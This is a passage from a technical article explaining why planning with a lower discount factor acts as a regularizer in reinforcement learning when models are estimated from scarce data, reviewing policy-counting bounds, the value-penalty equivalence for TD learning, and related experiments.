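# Lowering the discount factor as a hidden prior in reinforcement learning, and when that prior is wrong

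## Planning with a shorter horizon than the task has

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent makes a sequence of decisions, each of which earns a reward and affects which situation comes next. The agent weighs immediate rewards against later ones using a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The task normally specifies this factor, but an agent with limited data about its environment often does better if it plans with a lower one, even when its performance is measured by the task's original discount factor. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, call this practice discount regularization. Regularization is any technique that keeps a learner from fitting a small dataset too closely.

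The practice is common. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) lists uses in mobile health, medicine and education, particularly where data are scarce. Some of these set the discount factor to zero, so only the immediate reward counts. Researchers typically train programs on Atari games with a discount factor below 1 but judge them on the undiscounted score, as *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) points out. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from a fixed dataset and people's stated preferences, lowers the discount factor only at data points where the value estimates vary most.

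### Decision problems and discounting

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state s′, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A state-action pair is a state together with an action available in it, and most of what follows concerns how much data an agent has on each pair.

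A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Its value in a state s is the discounted reward it earns on average from there:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in s and following π.

The agent is short-sighted when γ is near zero and gives future rewards nearly full weight when γ is near one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that keeping γ below one also keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite, since no value exceeds Rmax/(1 − γ) if no reward exceeds Rmax.

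The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. It is a rough time scale rather than a cut-off. At γ = 0.9, a reward loses half its weight after six or seven steps, and a reward ten steps away still keeps about 35%. Equivalently, if the process ended with probability 1 − γ after every step, it would last 1/(1 − γ) steps on average.

To find the best policy it helps to have a value for each action as well as for each state. Write Q*(s, a) for the value of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

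Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. The best policy picks the action with the highest Q* in each state.

Planning means solving this equation for a known model. One standard method, value iteration, starts from any guess for Q*, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual proof that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy therefore grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon. The traditional reason for planning with a shorter horizon is that it takes less computation.

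### Two discount factors

Nothing forces the discount factor in the planning computation to be the one that defines the task. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, make the separation explicit. The evaluation discount factor γ belongs to the task and sets the standard for any policy. The planning discount factor, γp, is a setting of the algorithm, and whoever runs the algorithm may choose it freely. (Several papers call it the guidance discount factor.)

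Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait four steps for a reward of 5, and there are no other rewards. At a discount factor of 0.9, the delayed reward is worth 5 × 0.9⁴ = 3.28, so the agent waits. At 0.6, it is worth 5 × 0.6⁴ = 0.65, so the agent takes the 1. If the task has γ = 0.9, an agent that plans with γp = 0.6 takes a reward worth 1 over one worth 3.28 and loses 2.28.

The two options tie at a discount factor of about 0.67. Between that point and 0.9, the agent assigns waiting a different value but still waits, so it loses nothing. The choice of γp matters only if it changes the policy. Khetarpal and colleagues cite David Blackwell's general result from 1962 that every MDP has a discount factor above which the same policy stays optimal.

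Jiang and colleagues measure the damage by the planning loss. Take the policy that is optimal under γ in the true environment, and the policy that the agent actually computed with γp and whatever model it had. Evaluate both in the true environment, both under γ. The planning loss is the largest difference between their values in any state:

planning loss = max over s of | V^best(s) − V^computed(s) |.

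The experiments use an average over states instead, which is less sensitive to one bad state. The formula does not include how well the computed policy performs in the agent's own model.

With a perfect model, lowering γp cannot reduce this loss, because planning with γp = γ gives the optimal policy by definition and the loss is already zero. A shorter horizon saves computation but may reduce reward.

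### Planning from an estimated model

In practice the agent rarely knows the transition probabilities and has to estimate them. The simplest estimate is the observed frequency. If the data contain n transitions from a state-action pair, and c of them ended in state s′, then the estimated probability of s′ is c/n. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the one under which the observed data are most probable. Certainty equivalence means planning as if this estimate were exactly true. It separates estimation from planning, so the planning stage can use any method for known MDPs.

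Estimating probabilities by counting is crude when there are few observations. With two observations of a state-action pair, the estimated probability of any next state can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A next state that occurs one time in ten will be missing from both observations 81% of the time, and the agent will then plan as though it could never happen.

Errors in the transition model compound over the horizon. If they throw off the expected value of the next state by at most e in any state, the identities derived by Chen and colleagues imply that the estimated value of a fixed policy can be off by as much as γe/(1 − γ). This is 9e when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 99e when it is 0.99. Khetarpal and colleagues explain the intuition that an inaccurate model accumulates error along the planned trajectory, so a shorter trajectory accumulates less.

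The planner can also overfit. Errors in the counts are as likely to make a policy fixed in advance look worse than it is as better. But a planner searches over all policies for the one with the highest value in the estimated model, and this search favors policies that look better in the data than they are. Chen and colleagues therefore split the loss into the estimation error for the optimal policy and the estimation error for the chosen one. Standard probability bounds handle the first error because the optimal policy does not depend on the data. The second needs much more careful analysis, because the same sample produced both the chosen policy and the model used to evaluate it.

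With rewards between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues show that certainty equivalence comes within η of the optimal value in every state once there are about 1/((1 − γ)³η²) samples of each state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithms, and that no method improves on this in the worst case. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the requirement by a factor of a thousand for the same η, but that accuracy is for a problem with a shorter horizon than the one the agent faces. They also find that any method needs roughly 1/(1 − γ) samples per pair, or around 100 at γ = 0.99, to guarantee beating a random guess, and many datasets have far fewer. These are worst-case figures and a typical problem may need far less data, but they suggest that ordinary planning at a long horizon is unreliable when data are scarce.

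The choice between 1 now and 5 later shows how a low planning discount factor can help. Suppose each of the four steps of waiting succeeds with probability 0.7, and a failure leaves the agent with nothing. The delayed reward then arrives 24% of the time, so waiting is worth 0.79 at a discount factor of 0.9, and the agent should take the 1. If the agent has only two observations of each step, about one dataset in four contains at most one failure in total. Waiting then appears to be worth at least 1.64 to an agent planning at 0.9, so it waits, for an expected loss of 0.21. An agent planning at 0.6 never makes this mistake, because its estimate of the value of waiting cannot exceed 0.65, whatever the data contain.

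But in the original environment, where waiting always succeeds, the same agent still takes the 1 every time and loses 2.28, and no amount of data will correct it. Lowering the discount factor therefore amounts to a bet on the kind of environment the agent is in. Here the bet loses on average unless risky environments are much more common than safe ones.

### Priors as regularizers

A more familiar way to place such a bet is with a prior, a belief about the transition probabilities that comes before the data. For probabilities over a finite set of next states the convenient choice is a Dirichlet distribution. It has one positive parameter αₖ for each possible next state k, and αₖ works like a number of imaginary transitions to that state. These imaginary observations are pseudo-counts. If the real data contain cₖ transitions to state k out of n, and the pseudo-counts add up to α₀, then the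 average belief after seeing the data (the posterior mean) is

(cₖ + αₖ) / (n + α₀).

The agent simply adds the imaginary observations to the real ones. The same expression can be rearranged as a weighted average of the data and the prior:

(1 − ε) × cₖ/n + ε × αₖ/α₀, with ε = α₀/(n + α₀).

The shrinkage weight ε is the share of the estimated model that the prior replaces. A planner can use the posterior mean in place of the raw counts and otherwise proceed as before. Rathnam and colleagues treat this as a form of regularization because it keeps a model estimated from little data from fitting that data too closely.

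With one pseudo-count on success and one on failure at each step of the waiting example, two observed successes give an estimated success probability of 3/4 instead of 1. In the risky environment, an agent planning with a discount factor of 0.9 and this prior waits only if all eight observations are successes, so it errs in about one dataset in seventeen instead of one in four. In the safe environment, it values waiting at 1.04, just above the immediate reward of 1, so it still correctly waits. With two pseudo-counts on each outcome, the value drops to 0.65 and the agent wrongly takes the immediate reward. More data corrects this mistake because, with α₀ fixed, ε falls as n grows. Ten observed successes per step are enough for the agent to wait under either prior.

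A good prior can also make a short planning horizon less necessary. Khetarpal and colleagues took a random MDP with ten states and two actions, estimated its transitions from between 5 and 50 samples per state-action pair, and mixed the counts with a prior model. As they gave the prior more weight, the planning loss fell and the best planning discount factor rose. Their prior was the true average model for the family of tasks, which nobody would have in practice, so the result shows how much good prior knowledge can help but not how easy it is to get.

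### Why a lower discount factor helps

Lowering the planning discount factor can only hurt when the model is perfect, but it often helps when the model is estimated, as Jiang and colleagues found in randomly generated MDPs. Error accumulating along the trajectory partly explains this, but it doesn't explain what the agent assumes when it shortens its horizon, or when it should expect that assumption to fail.

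The literature contains four more precise accounts. Each describes the same procedure in different mathematical terms, so they are not strictly rivals, but they highlight different ways it can go wrong.

- Jiang and colleagues explain it as a limit on the policies that can win: for a given reward function, fewer policies can be optimal under any transition model when γp is low, which leaves less room to overfit.
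- Amit and colleagues show that, for several algorithms that learn values directly from observed transitions, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squares of the value estimates.
- Rathnam and colleagues prove that it yields the same policy as planning at γ with a share ε = (γ − γp)/γ of every transition distribution replaced by one fixed distribution, as if the agent had a prior belief that all actions lead to the same places.
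- Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which concerns learning from a fixed dataset without further interaction, interpret it as pessimism, meaning that the agent chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable model in a set around the estimated one.

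## A limit on which policies can be chosen

The standard remedy for overfitting in statistics is to search a smaller set of candidates. A polynomial with twenty coefficients can fit the noise in twenty data points by passing through all of them, which a polynomial with two coefficients is too simple to do. Jiang and colleagues argue that the planning discount factor γp works like the number of coefficients. Lowering it shrinks the set of policies that the planner could ever return, and the best size for that set depends on the amount of data.

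They first showed the resemblance in random MDPs with known rewards, an evaluation discount factor of 0.99, and 2, 5, 10 or 20 samples of each state-action pair. For each γp, they computed the best policy in the estimated model and measured its value under γ in both the estimated model and the true environment. As γp rose, the policy kept improving in the estimated model, but in the true environment it improved and then got worse. With more samples, the decline began at a higher γp. Training and test error show the same pattern when a statistician adds coefficients to a polynomial.

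### Counting the policies that could win

To make the analogy exact, Jiang and colleagues fix the states, actions and rewards, and allow any transition model. The set Π(γp) contains every policy that is optimal under γp for at least one transition model. They prove three claims about this set in their Theorem 1.

- At γp = 0 it contains exactly one policy, provided that no state has a tie for the highest immediate reward.
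- Raising γp never removes a policy from it, so the sets for lower discount factors sit inside the sets for higher ones.
- For some γp below 1 it contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. This requires only that some states offer a better top reward than others.

The claim about γp = 0 holds because only immediate rewards count at that value, so the transitions make no difference. The proof of nesting starts with a model in which a policy is optimal at the lower discount factor. It then gives every action the same extra probability of leaving the agent in its current state, so that the same policy is optimal in the modified model at the higher discount factor.

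The last claim can be shown with a rich state, which offers the highest reward of all, and a poor state, whose best reward is lower. For any policy that picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each of these two states, we can build a world that makes the policy optimal. In every other state, the policy's action leads to the rich state and all other actions lead to the poor one. An agent that follows the policy then stays in whichever of the two it has reached. If γp is high enough, the better destination outweighs any immediate reward the agent gives up to reach it, so the policy is optimal. The exponent contains |S| − 2 because the policy can choose any action in all but the rich and poor states.

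With ten states and two actions there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, and the theorem guarantees that at least 256 of them can be optimal when γp is high. That minimum is a quarter of the policies, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as "almost all" of them. The true number may be higher.

An action that earns less now can be optimal only if later rewards make up the difference. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every state's value under γp lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γp), so later rewards can make up for a difference of at most γp/(1 − γp). At γp = 0.1, this limit is 0.11. If each state has two actions with rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the rewards differ by more than 0.11 in about 79% of states, and in those states no dataset could change the agent's choice. At γp = 0.5, the limit is 1, so it no longer rules out any action.

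The set is also large at moderate values of γp. In a typical random problem of this kind with ten states, the top reward is about 0.95 in the rich state and 0.27 in the poorest one, and the construction that uses these two states already works when γp is about 0.6. Raising γp from there to 0.99 can increase the number of policies in the set at most fourfold.

Jiang and colleagues did not determine how the count grows between the extremes. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) estimated this growth by simulation in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For a fixed reward function with ten states and two actions, they drew random transition models until 5,000 in a row had produced no new optimal policy. The number of policies they found rose smoothly, roughly as 11e^γp − 10, to about 20 at γp = 0.99. This is far below 256, because random transition models almost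 never resemble the extreme ones in the proof. The result suggests that only a few policies are likely to be optimal in a typical random environment, but a guarantee for all environments still needs the full count.

This limit applies only when the rewards are fixed. If they could vary too, any policy could be optimal at any discount factor, under a reward function that gives a reward of 1 for the actions the policy picks and 0 for all others. This is a problem for one extension of the argument, to inverse reinforcement learning, where an algorithm infers an expert's rewards from the expert's behavior. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) hold the transitions fixed and count the policies that are optimal for some reward function with a single best immediate reward in each state. They state that this count is one at a discount factor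 of zero and rises as the discount factor increases. But the reward function described above meets their condition for any policy, so the set contains every policy at every discount factor. Their experimental results may still be right. On four grid-based tasks with a true discount factor of 0.99, a lower one reproduced the expert's choices best at every amount of data they tried. But a shrinking set of policies, at least as they define it, cannot explain that result.

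### From a count to a bound on the loss

Theorem 2 of Jiang and colleagues turns the count into a limit on the planning loss. It assumes that the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and Rmax, and has n samples of every state-action pair. With probability at least 1 − δ,

planning loss ≤ Rmax × (γ − γp) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γp)) + 2Rmax/(1 − γp)² × √( log(2|S||A||Π(γp)|/δ) / 2n ).

The first term, the horizon term, bounds the agent's loss from planning with γp in a perfect model. It equals Rmax times the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γp), and falls to zero as γp approaches γ. The second, the estimation term, bounds the loss from using an estimated model. It grows with γp and shrinks as data accumulate. With a moderate amount of data, the sum is lowest at an intermediate γp, and more data raises that value.

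The proof first uses the fact that, with non-negative rewards, switching from γp to γ can only raise a policy's value, and by no more than the horizon term. The remaining loss, measured under γp, is at most twice the estimated model's largest error in valuing either of two policies, the one that is best in the true model and the one that is best in the estimated model. Both belong to Π(γp) because the two models share the same rewards. The set therefore contains the policy that the planner will choose, but it does not depend on the data, so ordinary probability bounds apply to all its members.

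The last step is to limit the error for a single policy. A one-step error in the model causes an error at most 1/(1 − γp) times as large in the policy's value. The one-step estimate is an average of n samples that lie between 0 and Rmax/(1 − γp). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to be from its true mean, which gives the square root. The limit must hold for every state, action and policy in Π(γp) at once, so the number of these combinations appears inside the logarithm.

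Suppose there are ten states and two actions, with 20 samples of each state-action pair, γ = 0.99, Rmax = 1 and δ = 0.05. Every policy is worth between 0 and 100, so the loss cannot exceed 100. Each range below runs from the result when only one policy is counted to the result when all 1,024 are.

| γp | Horizon term | Estimation term | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0.8 | 99.8 |
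| 0.5 | 98 | 3.3 to 4.7 | 101 to 103 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 82 to 117 | 172 to 207 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 8,200 to 11,700 | 8,200 to 11,700 |

At γp = 0.9 the bound is about twice the largest possible loss, which is 100. It falls below 100 only at γp = 0, and then only by 0.2, so an agent that chose γp to minimize the bound would ignore the future entirely. With these settings, the minimum stays at γp = 0 until there are at least 50 samples of each state-action pair, and it takes more than 5,000 to reach 0.9. Arumugam and colleagues plotted the same bound for random ten-state problems and found that it favors the full horizon of γ = 0.99 only above 900,000 samples. The theorem therefore supports using a longer horizon with more data, but it doesn't help in picking a value. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, also call the bound loose and add that it ignores the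 structure of the environment.

The number of policies also has little effect on the formula in a problem of this size. Going from one possible policy to all 1,024 raises the estimation term by 43%, while raising γp from 0 to 0.99 multiplies the factor 1/(1 − γp)² by 10,000. That factor comes from errors that recur at every step and from the wider range of values at a long horizon, so it would be present even with only one policy to consider. The number of policies matters more in larger problems, since its logarithm can grow in proportion to the number of states, but with 1,000 states and two actions it still multiplies the term by at most eight.

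Later work on certainty equivalence supports the same conclusion. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019) prove a much tighter guarantee that does not include the number of policies but still gets worse as the horizon grows. They note that with a simple argument covering all policies at once, the total number of samples would grow with the square of the number of states, whereas their bound grows only linearly.

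Counting can do better than this in one regime. Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, study tasks that last H steps and whose transitions may change from step to step. Their argument, which does count policies, shows that a total of about

|S||A|H³/η² × ( log(1/δ) + |S|H log|A| )

samples is enough to come within η of the optimal value. The last piece, |S|H log|A|, is the logarithm of the number of policies. They prove that no method can improve on this bound when δ is very small, which is when log(1/δ) swamps the count. So the counting argument is at its best where the count hardly matters. None of this contradicts Theorem 1. It does suggest that the size of the policy set is a minor reason why long horizons need so much data.

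### When the rewards are unknown too

Jiang and colleagues knew that counts give weak bounds, and they offer a second version that also drops the assumption of known rewards. It replaces the count with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit noise. To calculate it, we assign each data point a random sign, plus or minus one, and find the function in the set whose outputs best match the signs. The better the match, averaged over many random draws of the signs, the more easily the set overfits.

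Here each policy defines a function that maps an observed reward r and next state s′ to r + γp V(s′), where V is the policy's true value function under γp. The second bound keeps the horizon term, and its estimation term depends on the complexity of these functions at the worst state-action pair.

In this version, the set contains a function for every policy, including policies that no transition model could make optimal under γp, so a low γp no longer excludes any policy. It helps instead by compressing the values. When γp is small, all policies assign similar values to the possible next states, and functions that differ so little can't fit much noise.

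The bound favors an intermediate horizon only if the complexity rises with γp, or at least does not fall too fast. Jiang and colleagues do not prove this, but they measured the complexity in 10,000 random MDPs and found a clear increase on average. The bound is also no tighter in small problems. In the example with γp = 0.9 and 20 samples, it is about 348 even if the complexity is zero.

### Experiments

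The experiments support the prediction much better than the bounds do. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions. Each action in each state could lead to five randomly chosen states, with random probabilities, and average rewards were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent estimated rewards and transitions from 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of ten random actions each, or an average of 2.5 to 25 observations per state-action pair. For a pair that never occurred, it assumed a reward of 0.5 and an equal chance of every next state. The researchers drew 1,000 datasets of each size for every MDP and tried eleven values of γp from 0 to 0.99.

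For a typical MDP, the average planning loss was U-shaped in γp, with its minimum well below γ = 0.99. More data lowered the loss and moved the minimum to a higher γp. Across all 1,000 MDPs, the average best γp rose with the number of trajectories but stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. The best γp also rose with the amount of data in almost every individual MDP, so the pattern is not an artifact of averaging. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. The theory correctly predicts that the best horizon is short and grows with data, but it puts the best γp much too low, because the bound in Theorem 2 is lowest at γp = 0 for datasets this small.

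Jiang and colleagues also tested the idea with an exact model but approximate planning. They used RockSample, a benchmark in which a simulated rover with an unreliable sensor looks for valuable rocks. RockSample has far too many possible situations for exact planning, so they used UCT, which simulates many trajectories from the current situation and builds a search tree from them. The number of trajectories stood in for the amount of data, and the maximum depth of the tree stood in for the discount factor.

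They ran UCT with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 trajectories per decision and tuned its exploration setting separately at each depth. They tried depths of up to 20 steps, although episodes usually last hundreds. An intermediate depth earned the most reward in all three cases, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories. This extends the practical lesson to errors that come from too little search. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, which concerns a discount factor rather than a search depth and assumes a finite set of states. RockSample has infinitely many states when each state includes the rover's uncertainty.

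If limiting the set of policies is what helps, other ways of limiting it should help too. Arumugam and colleagues tried two. In the first, the planner searched for the best policy among those that took a random action a fixed share of the time. The results in random MDPs were almost a mirror image of those for γp. An intermediate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as data increased. But the researchers acknowledge that random actions make the future less predictable and may simply be another way of shortening the effective horizon, so this is hardly an independent test.

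Their other experiment is stronger evidence because it keeps the horizon fixed. They trained a neural network to predict the dynamics of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land gently, and then trained policies inside that learned model. The policies were networks with a single layer of 1 to 2,000 units. Performance in the learned model kept improving as the networks grew, but beyond about 250 units, performance in the real simulator got worse. Restricting policies directly can therefore reduce overfitting to a model, as the account of Jiang and colleagues requires. The experiment doesn't show whether a lower discount factor helps for the same reason.

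In deep learning, a long horizon may cause difficulty by making a single policy harder to learn, not by increasing the number of policies that could be optimal. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) points out that even with perfect value estimates, a network still has to learn which action is best in each state, and that this mapping can become more complicated as the horizon grows. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, find another mechanism. They trained policies to imitate recorded behavior, given a goal that the recording later reached, and then tested them only on nearby goals. Policies that had trained on more distant goals did much worse. The researchers' explanation is that a distant goal gives less information about which action to take now, so the network learns to rely less on goals in general.

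### Errors that do not come from limited data

A lower discount factor can help even when data are not limited. Jiang and colleagues credit *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, by Petrik and Scherrer, as the first paper to show that a short horizon can reduce loss when a model is inaccurate. The planner in that paper knows the environment but has too many states to store a value for each, so it fits an approximate value function. In Tetris, where every cleared line counts equally whenever it comes, the natural discount factor is 1. Planning with that discount factor cleared about 4,000 lines per game, while planning with one between 0.84 and 0.88 cleared a little over 20,000.

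Their analysis splits the loss into a discount error and an approximation error. The bound on the discount error is the same as the horizon term in Theorem 2. Under their assumptions, the standard bound on the approximation error grows as 1/(1 − γp)³, so lowering γp reduces it quickly. With γ = 0.9 and a small approximation error at each step, the sum of the two bounds is lowest at a γp of about 0.8.

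Petrik and Scherrer then argue against relying on this explanation. For any fixed environment, the true approximation error can grow no faster than 1/(1 − γp), so the standard bound exaggerates it at long horizons, by a factor of up to 1,000 at a discount factor of 0.999. The discount error grows at a similar rate, so it is no longer obvious that lowering γp helps. They propose instead that lowering it helps in Tetris because rewards are sparse. The board is ten squares wide and each piece fills four, so a player can clear at most one line every 2.5 moves on average, whereas approximation errors enter at every move. Shortening the horizon therefore removes more error than reward. This explanation concerns the timing of rewards and errors and does not involve the number of policies.

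### The same set of policies, different choices

Counting policies also leaves out which ones a planner will favor. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait four steps for a reward of 5. In a safe environment waiting always succeeds, while in a risky one each step fails 30% of the time. The set Π(γp) depends only on the rewards, which are the same in both environments, so the bound is the same too. Yet planning with a discount factor of 0.6 hurts the agent in the safe environment and helps it in the risky one.

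Lowering γp from 0.9 to 0.6 does not shrink the set in this example. The agent makes one decision, so there are two policies, and both are available at either value. Waiting belongs to Π(γp) if any transition model makes it optimal, and at 0.6 a model in which waiting leads directly to the reward of 5 does so. If the agent could then collect that reward again at every step, waiting could be optimal down to γp = 1/6. The agent takes the 1 at 0.6 because its model places the 5 four steps away, and the lower discount factor makes the delayed 5 worth less than the 1.

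Theorem 1 shows that a low discount factor can rule policies out, but it does not describe this tilt. The agent's behavior can change, for better or worse, long before any policy is ruled out. Five years after the theorem appeared, Amit and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet investigated the exact nature of the regularizer. They looked for it in the agent's learned value estimates.

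## A penalty on value estimates

Many reinforcement learning algorithms never estimate a transition model. They learn values directly from observed transitions, often by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988. The algorithm keeps an estimate V(s) of each state's value under some fixed policy. When it processes a transition from s to s′ with reward r, it moves V(s) part of the way toward r + γV(s′):

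V(s) ← V(s) + α × ( r + γV(s′) − V(s) ).

The learning rate α sets the step size, and the expression in parentheses is the TD error. The algorithm updates one estimate using another, V(s′), which may itself be wrong. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (2026) calls this bootstrapping.

Amit and colleagues study a batch version, which draws transitions at random from a fixed dataset and reuses each one many times. Running it with γp in place of γ applies discount regularization without a model.

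### One update written two ways

Proposition 1 of Amit and colleagues compares two runs of this algorithm that start from the same estimates and process the same transitions in the same order. One run simply uses γp. The other uses γ, with three changes:

- It multiplies every reward by γ/γp.
- It adds a penalty of w × V(s)², with w = (γ − γp)/(2γp).
- It multiplies the learning rate by γp/γ.

The two runs then produce identical estimates after every update. To see why, take a factor of γp/γ out of the TD error:

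r + γpV(s′) − V(s) = (γp/γ) × [ (γ/γp) r + γV(s′) − (γ/γp) V(s) ].

The bracket is like an ordinary TD error at discount factor γ with larger rewards, except that it subtracts (γ/γp)V(s) instead of V(s). The extra amount subtracted is V(s) × (γ − γp)/γp, or 2wV(s), which is the derivative of wV(s)² with respect to V(s). The factor in front of the bracket can be included in the learning rate. The same steps work when a neural network computes the values, because every term then multiplies the same gradient.

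With γ = 0.9 and γp = 0.6, the run at 0.9 has a penalty weight w of 0.25, rewards multiplied by 1.5, and a learning rate multiplied by two thirds. Suppose V(s) = 2, V(s′) = 3, r = 1 and α = 0.3. The run at 0.6 has a TD error of 1 + 1.8 − 2 = 0.8 and raises V(s) by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The run at 0.9 has a TD error of 1.5 + 2.7 − 2 = 2.2. Subtracting the penalty of 2 × 0.25 × 2 = 1 leaves 1.2, so this run also raises V(s) by 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24.

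The weight of 0.25 is correct when the objective has half the squared TD error, because the update uses the TD error itself. Amit and colleagues give the same weight in an objective with the full squared error, but it should be twice as large there.

The larger rewards multiply every estimate by the same number, so they change the size of the estimates but not how the states rank, at least in a table of values. A state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. The penalty alone would lower its estimate to 1.67, and the larger rewards raise it to 2.5, which is its value at a discount factor of 0.6.

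Amit and colleagues call the penalty activation regularization, a term from work on neural networks for language. *Revisiting Activation Regularization for Language RNNs* (2017) uses the term for a penalty that discourages network outputs far from zero. The more common L2 regularization penalizes the squares of the network's weights instead. In Amit and colleagues' penalty, the output is the value estimate.

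The result also holds for SARSA, which learns values of state-action pairs, with the same penalty weight. For updates that look m steps ahead before bootstrapping, the weight is (γᵐ − γpᵐ)/(2γpᵐ), or about 3.3 for m = 5 in the example. But the rewards within those m steps are still discounted by the lower factor, so the penalty replaces only part of the discounting.

Amit and colleagues' extension to least-squares TD (LSTD), which solves directly for the estimates at which the average update is zero, needs a correction. Their extra term multiplies each state's features by those of the next state, so it is not a squared penalty. Factoring out γp/γ, as above, gives a squared penalty, again with larger rewards.

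### How the penalty depends on the data

If the algorithm stores its estimates in a table, the average penalty over the dataset is

w × Σ d(s) V(s)²,

where d(s) is the share of transitions that start in state s. This is an L2 penalty weighted by visits. A state with 90% of the data carries nine times the weight of a state with 10%, and a state that never appears in the data carries none. Amit and colleagues concluded that rarely visited states receive the least regularization, and they predicted that a lower discount factor would help less when the data cover the states unevenly.

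The TD errors carry the same weights as the penalty, so d(s) cancels out. A rarely visited state has a small penalty, but it also has few observations to offset it. With w = 0.25, the penalty pulls every visited state's estimate a third of the way from its one-step target to zero, however many visits the state has had. An ordinary L2 penalty has the same weight in every state, so it pulls harder on the estimates of rarely visited states. If that weight is 0.05, it pulls the estimate 10% of the way to zero in the state with 90% of the data and 50% of the way in the state with 10%.

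A lower discount factor therefore regularizes all visited states equally, relative to the evidence for each. But a statistician would want more shrinkage where there are fewer observations. Ordinary L2 regularization provides that, so it should cope better with uneven data.

### Experiments on a small grid

Amit and colleagues tested these ideas in random environments on a 4×4 grid. One randomly chosen square gave an average reward of 1, and each of the others gave an average between −0.5 and 0.5. The agent could move in four directions or stay. Each square had its own random probability that a move would succeed, and a failed move left the agent where it was. In most experiments the agent only had to estimate the values of a policy that picked actions at random, at an evaluation discount factor of 0.99. The researchers scored the estimates by their Euclidean distance from the true values,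 so an error counted equally in every state, and averaged the results over 1,000 environments.

They first varied the amount of data, from one to eight trajectories of 50 steps. With little data, lowering the discount factor in TD learning markedly improved the estimates, and ordinary L2 at the full discount factor helped by a similar amount. With LSTD, both methods helped at every dataset size, and the unregularized estimates were worse than those from TD learning. The results were similar on a second measure that compared only the ranking of the states. This is reassuring because a penalty can reduce errors in the size of the estimates without making them more useful for decisions.

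The difference between TD learning and LSTD may come from stopping TD learning early. Amit and colleagues started it from estimates of zero and ran 5,000 updates with a declining learning rate. If the data cover all 16 states evenly, those updates should remove only about 43% of the initial error in the states' average value at a discount factor of 0.99, but more than 99% at 0.9. Stopping early keeps estimates close to zero, much as a penalty does, so the supposedly unregularized TD estimates already had some regularization. LSTD is the cleaner test because it doesn't have this added regularization.

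The researchers tested LSTD with 400 transitions and varied how far the data were from an even spread over the states. As they had predicted, lowering the discount factor helped most when the data were close to even. But the benefit of ordinary L2 declined in the same way as the data became less even. The weight of the L2 penalty does not depend on how often each state is visited, so the weighting in the discount penalty cannot fully explain the decline. Perhaps very uneven data contain too little information about some states for any pull toward zero to compensate. The experiment therefore does not confirm the reasoning behind the prediction. Rathnam and colleagues later tested uneven data more directly.

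Finally, they varied the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the agent's location no longer depends on where it started. They adjusted the transition probabilities to give mixing times from 1.5 to 24 steps and used LSTD on two trajectories of 50 steps. Both kinds of regularization helped more when mixing was slow. In the slowest case, a trajectory covers only two mixing times, compared with 33 in the fastest, so it may miss much of the environment, and the estimates are noisier.

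Amit and colleagues gave the opposite advice in the abstract of their conference talk, saying that fast mixing makes an environment suitable for a lower discount factor. The paper's discussion of related work includes a similar remark, after mentioning Sham Kakade's 2001 result that lowering the discount factor introduces less bias when mixing is fast, if the goal is long-run average reward. The two claims are compatible because a short horizon does less harm when mixing is fast but brings more benefit when mixing is slow. On the grid, the added benefit under slow mixing outweighed the added harm.

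Later theory supports the part about the benefit. Metelli, Mutti and Restelli (2023), in *A Tale of Sampling and Estimation in Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, study the estimation of a discounted average from N samples. They prove that the error is in the worst case at least of the order of

1/√( N(1 − βγ) ),

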